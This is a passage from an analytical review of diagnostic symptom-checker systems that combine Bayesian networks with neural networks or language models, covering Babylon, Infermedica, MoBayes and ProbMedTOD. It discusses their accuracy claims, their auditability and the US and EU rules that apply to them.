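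The final list can't be explained in the same way. The Diagnosis Agent ranked bronchiectasis first, followed by asthma, tuberculosis, pulmonary edema and pneumonitis, even though the network gave tuberculosis a posterior of 0.15% and pneumonitis 25.48%. In its written reasoning, the agent cites blood, fever and night sweats for tuberculosis, and the lack of risk factors for inhaling food or liquid against pneumonitis. Those are sensible medical points, and a doctor might well want to exclude tuberculosis. But no number shows how much weight they received, and the agent doesn't mention that it reversed the network's order for the two diseases. An audit trail for ProbMedTOD should show the two rankings side by side and give a reason for any difference this large.

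## Symptom checkers in public use: Babylon and Infermedica

Babylon Health, a British company, and Infermedica, a medical software company, built symptom-inquiry agents for public use rather than research. Both combined a Bayesian network with neural components and promoted the network as a reason to trust the product. But they kept their networks private, so the readable probabilities help only people who have access to them.

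### Babylon's disease network

Babylon's network had three layers, for risk factors, diseases and symptoms, and used the noisy-OR rule. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020) reports that several medical experts independently estimated the network's conditional probabilities, and that its priors came from epidemiological data, including the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how common diseases are by age, sex and region. The company could therefore adapt the network to another country by changing the priors. Unlike MoBayes, the network allowed a patient to have more than one disease.

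A second model used the posteriors for triage, deciding how urgently a patient needed care. For each of six recommendations, from self-care to calling an ambulance, it multiplied each disease's probability by the harm the recommendation would do to a patient with that disease, then summed the results. It then added a penalty to discourage unnecessary urgency and chose the recommendation with the lowest total.

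If a cold has a probability of 0.90 and staying at home with it does 1 unit of harm, it adds 0.9 to the expected harm of staying at home. A heart attack with a probability of 0.02 and a harm of 100 units adds 2, so the less likely disease matters more. Fixed rules for certain dangerous combinations of symptoms took priority over this calculation. An auditor would need the harm estimates and the rules, as well as the probability tables, to check the triage advice.

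### The universal marginalizer

Exact inference in a network of this size was too slow for a live conversation. Douglas, Zarov and colleagues (2017), in *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models*, trained a neural network to approximate it:

1. A program draws an invented patient from the Bayesian network, with a value for every risk factor, disease and symptom.
2. It hides a random selection of these values.
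3. The neural network receives the remaining values and estimates the probability of every variable.
4. Training compares the estimates with the complete patient and adjusts the neural network.

After training on enough simulated patients, the neural network's estimates approach the Bayesian network's posteriors, and it computes them all in one fast pass. In *Universal Marginalizer for Amortised Inference and Embedding of Generative Models*, Walecki, Buchard and colleagues (2018) used about 300 billion simulated patients for a medical network of about 1,200 variables, and training took six days on one graphics processor.

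The approximation was good on average but could be far off for individual variables. In the best version that Douglas and colleagues tested, the average error was about 0.005, but the largest error in each test case averaged about 0.30. Most of the variables in such a network are diseases and symptoms that the patient almost certainly doesn't have, so a low average is easy to achieve. With an error of 0.30, the neural network might give a disease a posterior of 0.10 or 0.70 when the true value is 0.40.

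Both papers therefore use importance sampling as a correction. The program draws many possible explanations of the patient's symptoms, using the neural network's estimates to decide which to draw most often. It then weights each explanation by its probability under the Bayesian network divided by its probability of being drawn.

The next table applies this to the earlier worked example, after the patient answers yes to cough and lung rales. The neural network's probability for pneumonia is an assumed value of 0.60, while the correct posterior is 0.857. The product is the prior multiplied by the conditional probabilities of the two answers.

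| | Respiratory infection | Pneumonia | Hand-foot-and-mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural estimate | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Expected draws out of 1,000 | 390 | 600 | 10 |
| Product from the probability table | 0.021 | 0.126 | 0.0001 |
| Weight (product ÷ neural estimate) | 0.054 | 0.210 | 0.010 |
| Draws × weight | 21 | 126 | 0.1 |
| Corrected posterior | 0.143 | 0.857 | 0.001 |

The correction recovers the right answer because the weights come from the probability table. If the neural estimate is poor, the program needs more draws, but with enough of them the result is the same. With too few, a disease to which the neural network wrongly assigns a near-zero probability may never be drawn.

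The correction matters a lot to an auditor because, without it, the posterior comes from a neural network and can't be traced to particular table entries. If a doctor changes an entry, the change has no effect until the company retrains the neural network, which Walecki and colleagues say it must do for each new Bayesian network. With the correction, a changed entry affects the weights immediately, and the auditor can check the result by repeating the calculation with more draws.

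Babylon used deep learning to speed up inference and to interpret patients' messages, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019). Baker and colleagues cite the universal marginalizer as one of several inference methods but don't specify which produced the answers patients received. A log of the product's posteriors would have needed to record the inference method and the number of samples drawn.

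### Ranking diseases by what they explain

In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (2020), Richens, Lee and Johri of Babylon argue that ranking diseases by posterior probability is a mistake, because a patient can be likely to have a disease that has nothing to do with the symptoms. In their example, an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Smoking makes emphysema likely, but emphysema probably isn't causing these symptoms, so a doctor would suggest something like angina instead.

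They call ranking by posterior "associative" and propose a "counterfactual" ranking, which considers what would happen to the symptoms if the patient's diseases were different. They define two scores:

- **Expected disablement** is the number of present symptoms that would be expected to disappear if the patient were cured of the disease.
- **Expected sufficiency** is the number of present symptoms that would be expected to remain if every other possible cause were removed.

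Suppose a smoker has a 0.30 probability of emphysema and a 0.10 probability of angina before reporting chest pain. In this simplified network, angina causes chest pain with probability 0.6, emphysema never does, and the leak is 0.20. The probability of chest pain is 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.248.

| | Emphysema | Angina |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior after chest pain | 0.300 | 0.274 |
| Expected sufficiency | 0 | 0.1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.248 = 0.242 |
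| Expected disablement | 0 | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 ÷ 0.248 = 0.194 |

Emphysema has the highest posterior probability, but angina ranks first on both counterfactual scores. Angina's disablement score is lower than its sufficiency score because curing angina wouldn't stop pain that also had another cause.

Anyone with the tables can recompute these scores. The general formula adds and subtracts terms for groups of present symptoms, much as Quickscore does. But the scores are counts of symptoms, so they can exceed 1 when there are several symptoms and can't replace the posterior in a calibration test.

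Richens and colleagues tested both rankings on 1,671 vignettes, written descriptions of invented patients. Both rankings used the same Bayesian network, so any difference came from the ranking. Each of 44 doctors diagnosed at least 50 of the vignettes and listed as many diseases as they wanted, 2.58 on average. For each vignette, the program returned a list of the same length as the doctor's. An answer counted as correct if the right disease was anywhere on the list.

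| | Average accuracy | Doctors matched or beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.40% | |
| Associative ranking | 72.52% | 23 of 44 |
| Counterfactual ranking | 77.26% | 33 of 44 |

The counterfactual ranking placed the correct disease higher than the associative ranking did in 24.7% of vignettes and lower in 1.9%. Improvements were most common for very rare diseases (33% of vignettes, against 15% for very common ones). Most of the benefit came further down the list, and accuracy for the top-ranked disease alone rose by only 2.5%.

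This is good evidence that the counterfactual ranking works better on vignettes, because the test is large and the comparison is well controlled. It is weaker evidence about patients. A vignette writer starts from a disease and lists its effects, which suits a method that looks for causes. The program also received the symptoms already coded and asked no questions. However, it was at a disadvantage because the doctors could read extra case notes that it couldn't use.

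### The 2018 claims and their critics

In June 2018, Babylon announced at the Royal College of Physicians in London that its system could diagnose common diseases as well as doctors. The evidence was *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018), by Razzaki, Baker and colleagues. General practitioners played patients from 100 vignettes while seven other doctors and the Babylon system questioned them. An independent judge then assessed whether each triage recommendation was safe (urgent enough) and appropriate (neither too urgent nor too relaxed).

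Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, noticed that Doctor B, one of the seven, did far worse than the others and saw the most cases. The last column shows the doctors' average without Doctor B, calculated from the published results.

| | Babylon | All seven doctors | Without Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right disease on the list | 80.0% | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of listed diseases that were right | 44.4% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
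| Safe triage | 97.0% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| Appropriate triage | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.6% |

Babylon's narrow lead in the second row disappears without Doctor B, but its lead in safe triage remains. Three of the company's doctors also judged the triage, and all three rated Babylon's advice safe slightly more often than the tested doctors' advice on average. However, one of them rated Babylon's advice appropriate in only 74% of cases, compared with 83.5% for the tested doctors. With 100 vignettes, the margin of error for the 80% figure is about eight points, so the test can't show whether Babylon was as good as the doctors or several points worse.

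Coiera also objected to the test's design. The vignettes covered only diseases in Babylon's network, some of the people playing patients worked for the company, and a person had to enter what the "patient" said into the system. That person might have made medical judgments that were counted as Babylon's.

Babylon's claim about a medical exam was weaker still. According to MobiHealthNews' *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*, Babylon said its system scored 81% and that the average pass mark for doctors was 72%. A pass mark is the minimum needed to pass, not what doctors typically score. Coiera adds that the questions left out topics the system didn't cover, and that an answer counted as correct if the right disease was among the system's first three suggestions. The system succeeded on 75% of 36 questions from one part of the exam and 87% of 15 from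 another. Babylon's 81% matches the simple average of these two figures, but counting all 51 questions equally gives 78%.

In a November 2018 letter in *The Lancet*, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, Fraser, Coiera and Wong concluded that Babylon's study gave no convincing evidence that Babylon could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do significantly worse. Babylon told Undark that it stood by the results but called the study preliminary.

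The peer-reviewed version by Baker and colleagues, published two years later, adds confidence intervals, omits the exam and states that the results can't be directly applied to real patients. It also includes results for 30 vignettes from an earlier study by other researchers. Babylon ranked the right disease first in 70% of them, compared with 75% for three doctors, and in the top three in 97%, compared with 90%. With only 30 cases, both differences could be due to chance.

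### Infermedica's Conversational Triage

Infermedica sold symptom checkers based on a Bayesian engine for years before it added a language model. In April 2025, its *Launching Conversational Triage* introduced a product in which a language model handles the conversation with the patient and the Bayesian engine does the medical reasoning, similar to MoBayes. Patients can describe vague complaints, correct earlier answers and ask for explanations. The company says that more than 40 doctors maintain the medical knowledge base.

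Infermedica describes the reasoning as "explainable, deterministic, and fully transparent". According to its developer documentation, a hospital or other customer can request a record of the reasoning after each turn. Infermedica says this record is meant for clinicians and auditors, not for patients during the conversation. In the sample record, migraine has a probability of 0.42, headache is marked as present, and a short summary gives the headache as the reason for asking about duration next.

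This provides much of an audit trail, but an auditor couldn't recompute the 0.42 because the sample record contains no priors or conditional probabilities. It also doesn't show how much information the question about duration was expected to provide, or how other questions scored.

Customers can still test the engine by changing its inputs. According to Infermedica, the same coded answers always produce the same output. A customer could submit a case twice, with and without lung rales, and use the change in the probability of pneumonia to calculate how much weight the engine gives rales, as in the audit of BR-Agent's pneumonia case. This calculation works only if the engine's probabilities are true posteriors.

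Two things limit such tests. The engine changes over time, so a customer repeating an old case needs the same version. According to Infermedica's list of updates, a January 2025 release changed how the engine selects some questions. The guarantee of identical output also covers only the engine's response to coded answers, not whether the language model coded the patient's words correctly. Incorrect coding was the most common source of error in the MoBayes tests.

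In its launch announcement, Infermedica compares Conversational Triage with GPT-4o on 120 vignettes. GPT-4o recommended overly urgent care in about 12 more vignettes, a difference of 10 percentage points. It asked 7.1 questions on average, while Conversational Triage asked 18.0. The company reports higher triage accuracy than GPT-4o but doesn't give the accuracy figures in the announcement. Current language models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so the comparison is a poor guide to how the product would rank today.

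### Independent tests and real users

Infermedica's older symptom checker, Symptomate, has been tested independently, though Conversational Triage apparently has not. Hill, Sim and Mills compared free symptom checkers in Australia in 2020. According to Infermedica's *Research Studies*, Symptomate was the most accurate, listing the right condition first in 61% of cases and in the first three in 77%. Infermedica says that on its own 120 vignettes, Conversational Triage performed about as well as Symptomate, so these figures are a rough guide to its accuracy. But unlike Conversational Triage, Symptomate has no language model that could misread a free conversation.

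Symptomate's scores are high for a symptom checker. *Study: Symptom checkers' diagnostic, triage accuracy is low* (Olsen) reports on a review of ten studies covering 48 symptom checkers, in which the right diagnosis came first in 19% to 38% of cases. The studies used different cases, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with Symptomate's.

More than 17,000 people used Conversational Triage in a usability study that began in November 2024. The company reports that almost 60% of users of the latest version complete the interview. This rate is a measure of usability. To measure whether the advice was right, researchers would need to follow users and find out what illness each one had.

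A 2026 trial shows why vignette tests aren't enough. The University of Oxford (2026) reports that members of the public who consulted language models about medical scenarios made no better decisions than people who used web searches or their own judgment. According to UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the models did well when given the scenarios directly, but their accuracy fell sharply when people supplied the information. Participants often didn't know what information to give the model.

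A symptom checker that asks 18 specific questions might avoid part of this problem, since users don't have to decide what is relevant. They can still misunderstand a question or give a wrong answer. Babylon's 2018 test couldn't detect such errors, because general practitioners played the patients and knew what the medical terms meant.

### Who could inspect the networks

Babylon's chief scientist told Undark that staff could "look under the hood" of the company's network, and Baker and colleagues list the ability to audit the model internally as an advantage. Both claims are plausible given how the company built the network, but they don't mean that a patient or an outside researcher could inspect it.

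In September 2019, an anonymous doctor who posted criticism of Babylon online entered the details of a 59-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain and nausea into its chatbot. The chatbot suggested depression or a panic attack when the patient was a woman. For a man, it also suggested serious heart problems and advised going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance.

An employee could have traced this difference through the network. The priors varied by sex, so heart disease may have started with a lower probability for the woman. That small difference could have put it below the threshold for showing a disease to the user, which depended on both probability and severity. The harm estimates or the emergency rules could also have contributed. The doctor who found the problem could see only the two answers, so could not tell which explanation was right or whether the company later fixed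 the cause.

Outside researchers had slightly more access. Babylon published its 100 test vignettes and the range of disease rates behind its priors, but Coiera pointed out in 2018 that missing details about the model made independent replication hard. *Publisher Correction* (2020), by Richens, Lee and Johri, reports that the journal's source data file for the counterfactual study was changed to remove "sensitive intellectual property". In *Author Correction* (2021), the same three researchers announced that they had released their code and data publicly, but anyone who wanted the complete clinical dataset still had to apply to a Babylon committee, sign a non-disclosure agreement and work inside the company's computer network. The 2021 correction also disclosed that all three were Babylon employees, although the original paper had declared no competing interests.

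The MHRA, the UK's medical devices regulator, could investigate Babylon but told the public little. David Watkins, an NHS cancer specialist, had recorded cases in which the chatbot seemed to miss heart attacks and other serious conditions. Babylon called him a "troll" but accepted 20 of his examples as genuine errors. *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, 2021) quotes a letter in which the MHRA told Watkins that his concerns were "all valid" but that confidentiality prevented it from discussing any specific investigation. Babylon replied that the regulator had imposed no penalties. Two months later, the MHRA refused a request for its correspondence about Babylon, citing a law that bars it from disclosing such information while the business exists (*Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)*, MHRA, 2021).

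Babylon went public in 2021 at a valuation of $4.2 billion, and its US business entered bankruptcy in August 2023. The British division that held the symptom checker and triage tools filed to appoint administrators the same month, according to Sifted's *Babylon finds buyer for its UK business* (2023). The US company eMed bought most of the British assets, and HLTH's *Bankrupt digital health company Babylon sells U.K. assets for just $620,000* (2023) puts the price at £500,000. Access to the full clinical dataset had depended on a committee, a computer network and an agreement that all belonged to Babylon.

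Infermedica gives outsiders more to examine, although it also protects its network. Infermedica's *Condition details* explains that users can see which of their answers support or conflict with each suggested condition. According to one version of its documentation, Infermedica limits explanation requests to 60 pieces of evidence to prevent "reverse-engineering attempts". Trial accounts also have limited access to explanations.

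| | Babylon | Infermedica |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | the whole network | the whole network |
| Hospitals and other customers | no published equivalent of a record for each turn | probabilities, evidence and a short reason for each turn |
| Patients | possible causes and recommended care | evidence for and against each condition |
| Outside researchers | papers, test vignettes, code for the counterfactual study | documentation and limited trial access |

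Companies have a commercial reason to keep the tables private, since building them takes years of doctors' work. They could still let an independent team inspect the tables under a confidentiality agreement and publish its findings without the numbers. Without that access, outsiders can submit pairs of cases that differ in one detail, as the anonymous doctor did with the patient's sex. Thousands of pairs could reveal which details change the advice, but only someone with the tables could trace a suspicious change to the entry that caused it.

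## What an auditor can check in each system

Outsiders could check little of Babylon's product because the company kept its probability tables private. Even with the tables, an auditor could recompute only the steps that follow a written formula, and most of these systems use a neural network for at least one step between the patient's answer and the diagnosis.

The table shows where that happens. The last column is for an auditor who has the probability tables and a log of the coded answers, but no copy of the neural networks. The table omits BED-LLM, whose developers did not test it on diagnosis.

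| System | Priors | Conditional probabilities | Reads the answer | Chooses the question | Issues the diagnosis | An auditor can recompute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (2018) | none | none | takes coded answers | neural network | neural network | nothing |
| BSODA | neural network | neural network | takes coded answers | neural network | second neural network | nothing |
| AMIE | none | none | language model | language model | language model | nothing |
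| Guan and Baral's system | equal | counts or public databases | takes coded answers | information gain | Bayesian network | posterior, question, diagnosis |
| BR-Agent | counts, then reward training | counts and guesses, then reward training | takes coded answers | two matrices of counts, weighted by a neural network | Bayesian network | posterior, diagnosis; also the question if the log includes the weight μ |
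| DiagnosisGPT | none | none | language model | language model | language model | only whether the stated confidence passed the threshold |
| MedKGI | text similarity | number of links in a knowledge graph | language model | language model, from a ranked list | language model | posterior, ranked list |
| MoBayes | counts, or equal | counts, or a language model's estimates | text patterns and language model | information gain | Bayesian network | posterior, question, diagnosis |
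| ProbMedTOD | language model's estimates | language model's estimates | language model | language model | language model | posterior |
| Conversational Triage (Infermedica) | private | private | language model | Bayesian engine | Bayesian engine | nothing without the private tables |

An auditor can recompute everything that follows the coded answer in only two systems, Guan and Baral's and MoBayes. ProbMedTOD computes its posterior much as MoBayes does, but its language model then makes every decision.

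An auditor who has a copy of a neural network can rerun it and compare the output with the log. Kesmen and colleagues run MoBayes's language model at temperature 0, which makes it pick the most probable wording each time, so a rerun should usually match the log. A match is good evidence that the log is genuine, but it doesn't explain why the model produced that output.

### Four separate checks

An auditor has to check whether the program recorded the evidence correctly, whether the posterior follows from the network's probability tables, whether those tables are medically right, and whether the stated reason for a question determined the choice of that question. A system can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

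To check the evidence, an auditor needs the patient's words and the question as the patient saw it, though neither system's log will show whether the patient misunderstood the question. In MoBayes, fixed text patterns code the clear answers, so an auditor can easily check these by running the patterns again. The language model codes the unclear answers under 13 written rules, one of which is to choose "unknown" over a firm "no" when a reply is vague. If a patient answered "not that I've noticed" and the log shows a firm "no", the auditor can point to the rule that the model may have broken. ProbMedTOD's log should also list the symptoms and risk factors that its search program retrieves, because its language model evaluates only those. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the search missed a finding or the language model rejected it.

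Checking the posterior is the easiest of the four checks. A hospital could have a second program recompute the posterior for every consultation overnight. This would catch software faults, altered logs and consultations that used an outdated table, but not misread answers or wrong table entries, which are much more likely causes of a wrong diagnosis.

To judge whether the tables are medically right, an auditor needs evidence from outside the system, such as patient records or a specialist's opinion. If an entry was counted from a set of patients, the auditor can start by checking whether they resemble the hospital's own. There is no such set to check for a language model's estimate, so the auditor has to find other evidence.

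A wrong table can also do harm that overall accuracy doesn't show. Kesmen and colleagues replaced MoBayes's counted priors with equal ones and tested both versions on the same 50 simulated patients.

| Diseases | Patients | Right with counted priors | Right with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 70% | 70% |
| Medium | 17 | 76% | 65% |
| Rare | 13 | 62% | 77% |
| All | 50 | 70% | 70% |

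With equal priors, the system made two fewer correct diagnoses among medium-frequency diseases and two more among rare ones. These differences are too small to establish the pattern, but it makes sense, since a disease with a low prior needs more evidence to be diagnosed. An auditor should therefore measure accuracy separately for common and rare diseases. The total number of correct diagnoses did not change, even though the counted priors differed by a factor of about 200 between the most and least common disease. Kesmen and colleagues attribute this to the minimum of 12 questions, which provides enough evidence to outweigh the prior. An auditor should probably spend more time on the conditional probabilities than on the priors.

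Fourth, an auditor can check why the system asked a question. In Guan and Baral's system and MoBayes, the program asks the question with the highest information gain, so a logged gain is the true reason, though it may mean little to a doctor. In the published pneumothorax consultation, MoBayes asked a patient with chest pain about the color of a rash, and the gain alone doesn't explain why. A more useful log would also name the diseases the answer was expected to separate.

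ProbMedTOD, AMIE and DiagnosisGPT write their reasons in sentences, and no formula links those sentences to the question the system asks. An auditor can test the link only by experiment, for example by changing the leading diagnosis while keeping the conversation the same, as proposed earlier for AMIE. The result would show how the system generally behaves, but not why it asked a particular question.

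### Why MoBayes and ProbMedTOD seem to disagree

Auditability would be easier to justify if the Bayesian part also made strong language models more accurate. Results from the two most recent systems seem to conflict on this, though the two tests differed in almost every respect. MoBayes with a small language model beat GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on simulated DDXPlus patients, whereas ProbMedTOD's network did not make Gemini 3.8 Flash more accurate.

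| | MoBayes | ProbMedTOD |
|---|---|---|
| What the test compares | small model with the network against large model alone | the same model with and without the network |
| Source of the DDXPlus tables | counts from 1.03 million simulated patients | Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimates |
| List of possible diseases | withheld from the large models | given to every model |
| Strongest models tested | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
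| Chooses the question | information gain | language model |
| Names the disease | Bayesian network | language model |
| Main measure | combined score for accuracy and coverage | mean reciprocal rank |
| DDXPlus patients | 50 for each simulator | 882 |

The first row alone shows there is no direct contradiction. Kesmen and colleagues never paired GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro with the Bayesian module, so their results don't show whether the module would help a strong model.

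The source of the probability tables probably explains most of the remaining difference between the two studies, because their results agree when a language model wrote the tables. In that version of the MoBayes test, the large models alone did slightly better than MoBayes, although Kesmen and colleagues write in their conclusion that MoBayes "still outperforms the standalone system". ProbMedTOD's network, whose tables Gemini 3.8 Flash estimated, didn't help Gemini either.

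ProbMedTOD's results with a network built from a million DDXPlus cases showed that better probability tables help small models. Saley and colleagues did not report this test for a large model.

The missing disease list probably matters too. Kesmen and colleagues ran a further test with random subsets of the DDXPlus diseases.

| Possible diseases | MoBayes | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 41% |
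| 20 | 86% | 34% |
| 30 | 79% | 41% |
| 40 | 78% | 39% |

Diagnosis should be much easier with 10 possible diseases than with 40, but the standalone model did no better because it was not told which 10 were possible. Kesmen and colleagues present MoBayes's steady accuracy as a strength of its design, but MoBayes also had the list of possible diseases, which is a large advantage. They suggest that a long list might confuse a standalone model, but they gave the list to only one, GPT-5.4-nano. In Saley and colleagues' tests, where every model had the list, Gemini 3.8 Flash used on its own ranked the right disease first for 70% of patients, compared with 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the MoBayes tests. The models and patients differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

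The choice of measure explains little, because MoBayes also leads on the plain share of correct first diagnoses, and ProbMedTOD's network still doesn't help Gemini by that measure. Errors in matching disease names also explain little. Kesmen and colleagues checked all 250 diagnoses that the standalone models gave in one test and found that the matching program had wrongly counted between 4 and 13 as correct and none as incorrect.

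The rule for choosing questions is harder to judge because how well it works depends on the tables. Choosing by information gain worked well in MoBayes with counted tables, but in ProbMedTOD, with estimated tables, it lowered Qwen3 32B's DDXPlus score from 0.61 to 0.51.

An average near zero can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. ProbMedTOD's network raised Gemini's score by 0.01 for DDXPlus patients who had another condition and lowered it by 0.04 for those who didn't. Qwen3 32B gained 0.03 in the first group and lost 0.03 in the second. The gains may come from the network's layer of risk factors, which includes past illnesses.

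Saley and colleagues could test the main explanation with one more run, giving Gemini 3.8 Flash the network they already have, which was built from a million cases. A score well above the 0.78 that Gemini reached alone would mean that poor tables had limited the network's performance.

Separating all the causes would take a larger experiment with one strong language model and the same 882 patients. Researchers would test eight versions, all with the disease list, covering every combination of tables (estimated or counted), question rule (language model or information gain) and final diagnosis (language model or network). Two more versions would use the language model alone, with and without the list, to measure the list's effect. The margin of error for a difference between two versions is about four percentage points with 882 patients, compared with about 18 with 50.

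Tables counted from DDXPlus would still have an unfair advantage, because the same simulator produced the test patients. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment on real patients, using tables counted from a different hospital's patients.

### Readable models and explanations added after training

Another way to make a neural network auditable is to train it first and explain it afterwards. A typical method changes the inputs slightly, measures how much the output changes, and identifies the inputs with the largest effect. This works with any model, including a deep Q-network, but the results can be misleading. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient has either lung rales or rapid breathing, and a particular patient has both. Removing either finding alone leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so a method that removes one finding at a time would score both as unimportant.

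Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues against relying on separate explanations of black-box models. In her view, an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation matches the model in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are. Rudin also finds that when the data consist of well-defined features and have been carefully prepared, simple, readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

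Coded symptoms are data of this kind, unlike a patient's sentences. Rudin's argument therefore supports the design of MoBayes, in which a neural network interprets the sentences and a readable model does the inference. Liu and colleagues likewise describe BR-Agent as interpretable by design, in contrast to methods that explain a finished neural network. But BR-Agent only partly meets Rudin's standard, because a neural network still sets μ and reward training can change what the table entries mean.

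In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London responds to the general demand for explanations by arguing that, where medical knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful tests of a system's accuracy can matter more than an account of how it reaches its answers. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and confident medical theories have often led to useless or harmful treatments.

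His argument seriously challenges the hybrid research systems, whose tests used simulated patients or stored records. AMIE has no probability table, but doctors have watched it question 100 real patients. If a hospital had to choose today between a posterior it can recompute and good evidence from real consultations, it should usually give more weight to the evidence.

Accuracy tests can miss dangerous errors. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), models trained on hospital records learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because doctors gave them more intensive care. Such a model would have scored well on past records, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. The researchers could see the error in a readable model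 and remove it.

A Bayesian network is readable but can still contain the same kind of error. In *Integrating Knowledge Graphs and Bayesian Networks*, Nzomo and Moodley (2025) built three networks to predict atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, from hospital records. They took the first network's arrows and risk estimates from medical literature. A program learned the second network entirely from the records. The third, a hybrid, combined the arrows from the literature with risks calculated from the records.

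| Network | Accuracy | Share of true cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Medical literature | 61.0% | 41.3% |
| Data | 78.4% | 83.0% |
| Hybrid | 76.0% | 87.0% |

The network learned from data was the most accurate, but some of its arrows made no medical sense and others pointed the wrong way. Nzomo and Moodley prefer the hybrid because doctors can relate its structure to what they know and each risk factor comes with the publications that support it.

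The loss in accuracy is uncertain and may be zero. The test set held about 448 patients, so the difference of 2.4 points is about 11 patients, well within the margin of error. A backward arrow also need not affect the diagnosis, because an arrow from fever to pneumonia can encode exactly the same probabilities as one from pneumonia to fever, and so give the same posterior. The direction matters when someone uses the network to predict the effect of a treatment or reads an arrow as a cause. Nzomo and Moodley also argue that the learned network overfitted to one hospital's patients. That is plausible, but they tested all three networks only on patients from that hospital.

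Their paper also contains an error, or a misprint, that a doctor auditing the readable model could find in a minute. In the network based on the literature, smoking has a weight of 0.8 and alcohol misuse 0.2. The stated reason is that heavy drinking affects the risk much more than smoking does, which would require the opposite weights.

A less obvious problem with the hybrid's probabilities is that the researchers trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without the disorder, though only 9% of patients in the full dataset had it. The hybrid gives a 78-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a history of alcohol misuse a 64% risk. If the true rate among patients like those in the study were 9%, that figure would correspond to a risk of about 15%.

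### Whether people notice the errors they can see

A published paper can contain a reversed weight, which raises the question of whether people catch a transparent model's mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Some saw how much each feature added to the price, and others saw only the final estimate.

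People who saw a short formula were better at predicting what it would do. But when the formula made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, those who could see its workings were less likely to correct it. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment itself.

Explanations added to medical models after training have done little better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without a model's advice, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favored pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind its advice, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points,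 which was not a statistically significant improvement. The highlighting often pointed to irrelevant parts of the image, which should have warned the clinicians.

Both experiments are good reasons to doubt that a table of posteriors will protect a busy doctor from a wrong diagnosis, even though neither used a Bayesian network and the apartment study involved members of the public. An auditor, however, has time to look for errors and a program to recompute the figures.

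Researchers could plant a false "yes" to lung rales in some consultation records and compare how many doctors notice it when shown the conversation alone, the conversation with the posteriors added, or the conversation with a warning that the answer was unexpected. The warning seems the most promising because it directs attention to one doubtful answer instead of adding more numbers.

### What US and EU rules require

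Neither US nor EU law requires that someone be able to recompute a diagnosis, but US law offers an incentive. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, which frees it from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) device rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains the agency's interpretation of the law and replaces a 2022 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also describes the revision.

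Software must meet four criteria to qualify. The fourth, as quoted in the FDA guidance, is that the software must enable a health professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state in plain language the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and how the developers built and validated the algorithm.

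This is much less than an audit trail, because a developer could supply that description without giving the doctor any conditional probabilities. MoBayes's record of each posterior would give the doctor more detail, but it wouldn't guarantee that the exclusion applies. The National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates. An agent that asks every question and names the disease itself is highly automated, and a doctor in an emergency department may have no time to study its record.

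Software for patients can't use this exclusion, because another criterion requires that the recommendations go to a health professional. The FDA's existing policies apply instead. Under its 2022 policy on device software, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for programs that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. A symptom checker for the public may therefore face no review requirement, even though its users are less able than health professionals to judge its reasoning.

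The EU's AI Act imposes direct duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Most diagnostic software needs this assessment. The Act applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

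Three articles of the Act matter most to an auditor. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor its operation. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organization using the system to interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets a person oversee the system, understand its limits and override it. None requires a probability table or a particular form of explanation. A complete log of ProbMedTOD's conversations, posteriors and written reasons might well satisfy them, although nobody could recompute its diagnoses.

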